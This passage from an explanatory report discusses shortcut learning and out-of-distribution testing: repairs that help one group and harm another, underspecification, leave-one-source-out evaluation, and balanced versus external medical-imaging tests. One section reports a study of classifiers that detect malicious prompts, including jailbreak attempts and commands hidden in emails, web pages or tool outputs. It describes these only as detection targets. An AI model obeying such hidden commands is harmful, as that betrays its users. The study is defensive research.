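| Background | not the limiting group | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not the limiting group | 85.8% |
| Both | at least 98.2% | at least 98.2% | 98.2% |

The watermark repair raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points, but it would make the model less accurate on a target in which only the background conflicts with the label. Whether a repair helps in use can therefore depend on the mix of groups in the target.

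Removing some shortcuts also doesn't teach a network to avoid others. When Alavi planted eight shortcuts in the cat and dog images and removed four of them, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on average in groups where only the remaining shortcuts were misleading. Eleven of the 15 groups became significantly worse and none improved. In the experiment with four shortcuts, the model incorrectly predicted that further repairs would not affect groups where only removed shortcuts conflicted. Accuracy in those groups fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this to images with a weak core feature, which the aligned shortcuts had helped the network classify.

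Inferred groups can also reflect different shortcuts depending on how long the first network trains. On UrbanCars, after one pass through the training data, the network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of the balanced validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When JTT gave extra weight to mistakes from the first pass, it reduced the background loss to 8.1 points but increased the object loss to 13.3. With mistakes from the second pass, the background loss was 23.3 points and the object loss was 5.3. A developer who uses a network's mistakes to define groups may test for a different shortcut depending on when that network stopped training.

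Li and colleagues also report Whac-a-Mole effects on ImageNet, but some of the evidence is weaker. For example, training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three images.

### Two explanations for the same training data

Two causal models can share a training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. Alavi proves a simple version of this result and connects it to *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022).

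Suppose the data contain two features, the bird and the background, and both usually point to the same class. In the first model, the bird is the core feature and the background may change in use. In the second, the roles are reversed. Consider only the images where the two features disagree. If the first model calls an image "class 1" because of its bird, the second calls it "class 0" because of its background. Every prediction is right under exactly one of the models, so

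conflicting accuracy under model 1 + conflicting accuracy under model 2 = 100%.

A classifier with 65% accuracy on conflicting images under the first model therefore has 35% under the second, and no classifier can exceed 50% under both. The proof also holds when the features sometimes conflict in the training data, because both models can assign the same labels to those training examples and still differ on the target.

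Somebody has to decide which feature defines the task. Class labels on a balanced set are so informative because they record that decision for each example. Unlabelled predictions can show that a classifier follows the background, but not whether it should. Labels can show this for the target only if the target uses the same definition of the class. Garg and colleagues' proof, described earlier, places a similar limit on estimates from unlabelled target inputs, so collecting those inputs would not remove the need for an assumption.

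*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many classifiers that score equally well on ordinary held-out data but behave differently in use. Which one it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

The UrbanCars results show that classifiers within one point of each other on the training mix can differ by more than 62 points when both shortcuts mislead, although these classifiers came from different training methods rather than different seeds. Ordinary training had 97.6% accuracy on the training mix and 28.4% when both shortcuts misled. A method that penalises large outputs had 97.3% and 61.2%. Li and colleagues' method, which trains a separate last layer for each type of image edit, had 96.7% and 90.8%.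 A set balanced for both shortcuts would separate these classifiers, but two classifiers that tie on that set could still differ on a third shortcut.

### Leaving out whole data sources

A developer who can't list every likely change can partly make up for this by holding back an entire source of data, such as one hospital or one website. The developer trains on the other sources, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. Each test then includes all the differences between the left-out source and the others at once, even those nobody suspected.

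In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this method to classifiers that detect malicious instructions to AI systems. Such instructions include requests for harmful information, attempts to bypass safety rules, and commands hidden in emails or web pages that an AI system reads. The data contained 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. Fomin merged two closely related datasets and left out each of the resulting 17 sources in turn. The linear classifiers used a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

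For comparison, Fomin used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every source appears in both training and testing. With activations from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when the test source was left out of training. Across four language models, the AUC was 0.996 to 0.999 under cross-validation and 0.829 to 0.920 when sources were left out. Fomin reports that the largest drop was 16.5 points, but the AUCs listed for that model, 0.998 and 0.829, differ by 16.9 points.

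The next table compares accuracy on six sources that came with their own test sets. In the first column of results, the classifier had trained on other prompts from the same source.

| Source | Source included in training | Source left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
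| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The two accuracies for each source come from different sets of prompts, so small differences may mean little. The deepset test, for instance, had only 116 prompts.

Source identity is an obvious shortcut in these data. Six sources were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to know the class. A separate classifier identified the source from the same kind of activations with 89.1% accuracy. But sources with only one class don't explain the whole drop. On five sources that contained a substantial share of both classes, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the source was missing from training.

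It is harder to show that shortcuts caused this drop. Fomin identified 14 shortcut features in a version of the classifier that used more interpretable features, but removing them changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, so he doesn't claim that they caused the drop. A new source may also contain attacks that are harder to detect or unlike anything in training. In addition, the pooled AUC compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier gives higher scores than another to all prompts, the pooled AUC can fall even when each ranks its own prompts well.

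Leaving out sources measures the total drop in performance without identifying its cause, while a balanced set can isolate one suspected cause but misses the others. A developer can combine the two by building a small balanced set within each source. If the groups where the suspected shortcut conflicts with the label do badly in every left-out source, the shortcut is a likely cause. If all groups do badly in one source, something else about that source has probably changed.

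### How much a left-out source can predict

The average accuracy over the left-out sources may be a poor prediction of accuracy on the next one. In Fomin's main experiment, mean accuracy was 80.6%, but accuracy on individual sources ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. The results also varied greatly with the language model. On prompts from InjecAgent, a source that hides commands in the output of software tools, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B. Both classifiers had almost perfect scores under cross-validation.

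If the target resembles another random draw from the same kind of sources, the lowest score among the tested sources is a rough lower limit for the target's score. With 17 tested sources and one new one, each of the 18 is equally likely to score lowest, so the new source has a 1 in 18 chance, or about 6%, of scoring below all the others. This ignores ties and the small difference between training on 16 sources and training on 17. With only three tested sources, the chance is 1 in 4, however many examples each contains. Adding examples makes each source's score more precise, but doesn't show how widely scores vary between sources, which requires testing more sources.

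The random-draw assumption can easily fail. Fomin warns that results on left-out sources will be too optimistic if the available sources share methods that the target doesn't, and can err in either direction if the sources don't represent real use. These results also don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the classifier. In medical data, if hospitals in every source treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain before taking the X-ray, leaving out one hospital won't remove the link between drains and the disease.

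Developers can also use left-out sources to choose a model's settings. Fomin traces the general protocol partly to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021). That paper treated model selection as part of the problem, because a method for unseen sources is incomplete without a way to choose its settings before target data arrive. As with a balanced set, a source used for selection can't also provide the final test, so the developer needs to leave out a second one. With 17 sources, trying every pair takes 136 training runs for each combination of settings. This is feasible for Fomin's linear classifiers, which train in minutes, but could take too much computation for large networks.

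### Balanced, clean and external medical tests

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) compared three kinds of test on the same networks. They trained ResNet-18 to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and malignant growths in skin images. In some training sets, they added a shortcut to every image of one class and none of the other. The shortcut was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random place.

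The *balanced* test set contained the planted shortcut equally often in both classes. The *clean* set contained no planted shortcut. The *external* set came from another source, which for the X-rays was a different institution. The table gives AUCs averaged over five training runs. For networks trained without a planted shortcut, the balanced column uses the test set with randomly placed squares.

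| Task | Shortcut in training | Balanced | Clean | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | none | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.737 |
| Chest X-rays | random square | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.688 |
| Chest X-rays | fixed square | 0.533 | 0.599 | 0.548 |
| Chest X-rays | noise | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.461 |
| Skin images | none | 0.808 | 0.811 | 0.677 |
| Skin images | random square | 0.612 | 0.745 | 0.556 |
| Skin images | fixed square | 0.600 | 0.672 | 0.557 |
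| Skin images | noise | 0.521 | 0.498 | 0.645 |

A test on clean images can miss much of the fault. The X-ray network trained with random squares scored 0.704 on clean images, only 0.05 below the network trained without them, but the difference was almost 0.20 on balanced images. When an image has no square, the network can still use what it has learned about the lungs. The clean result matters more to a hospital that plans to remove all such marks before using the classifier, but a hospital whose images still contain them in both classes needs the balanced result.

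A good balanced result is also weak evidence of how a network will handle other changes. The skin network trained without a planted shortcut scored 0.808 on the balanced set and 0.811 on the clean set, but only 0.677 on the external one. The planted square cannot explain this drop, because that network never trained with it. For X-rays, the corresponding drop was less than 0.02. The balanced scores did not indicate that the X-ray network would transfer much better than the skin network.

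Correcting for the planted shortcut did not remove this difference. Boland and colleagues trained a second set of networks with guidance from a teacher network trained on separate images without the shortcut. For skin images with random squares, this raised the balanced AUC from 0.612 to 0.805, close to the result without a planted shortcut. The external AUC also rose, from 0.556 to 0.666, but remained far below the balanced AUC.

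Of the faulty skin networks, the one trained with noise did worst on the balanced and clean sets but best on the external set. This reversal may be partly due to chance, since the external set had only 69 images per class. At an AUC of about 0.65, a set of that size gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.09. The reported variation between training runs doesn't include this uncertainty because every run used the same test images.

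An external test can also share a shortcut with the training data. Boland and colleagues balanced only the marks they had added, not real features such as chest drains. If the external hospital's images have the same link between drains and disease, a network could rely on drains and still score well. To check for this, a developer would need to balance drains within the external set.
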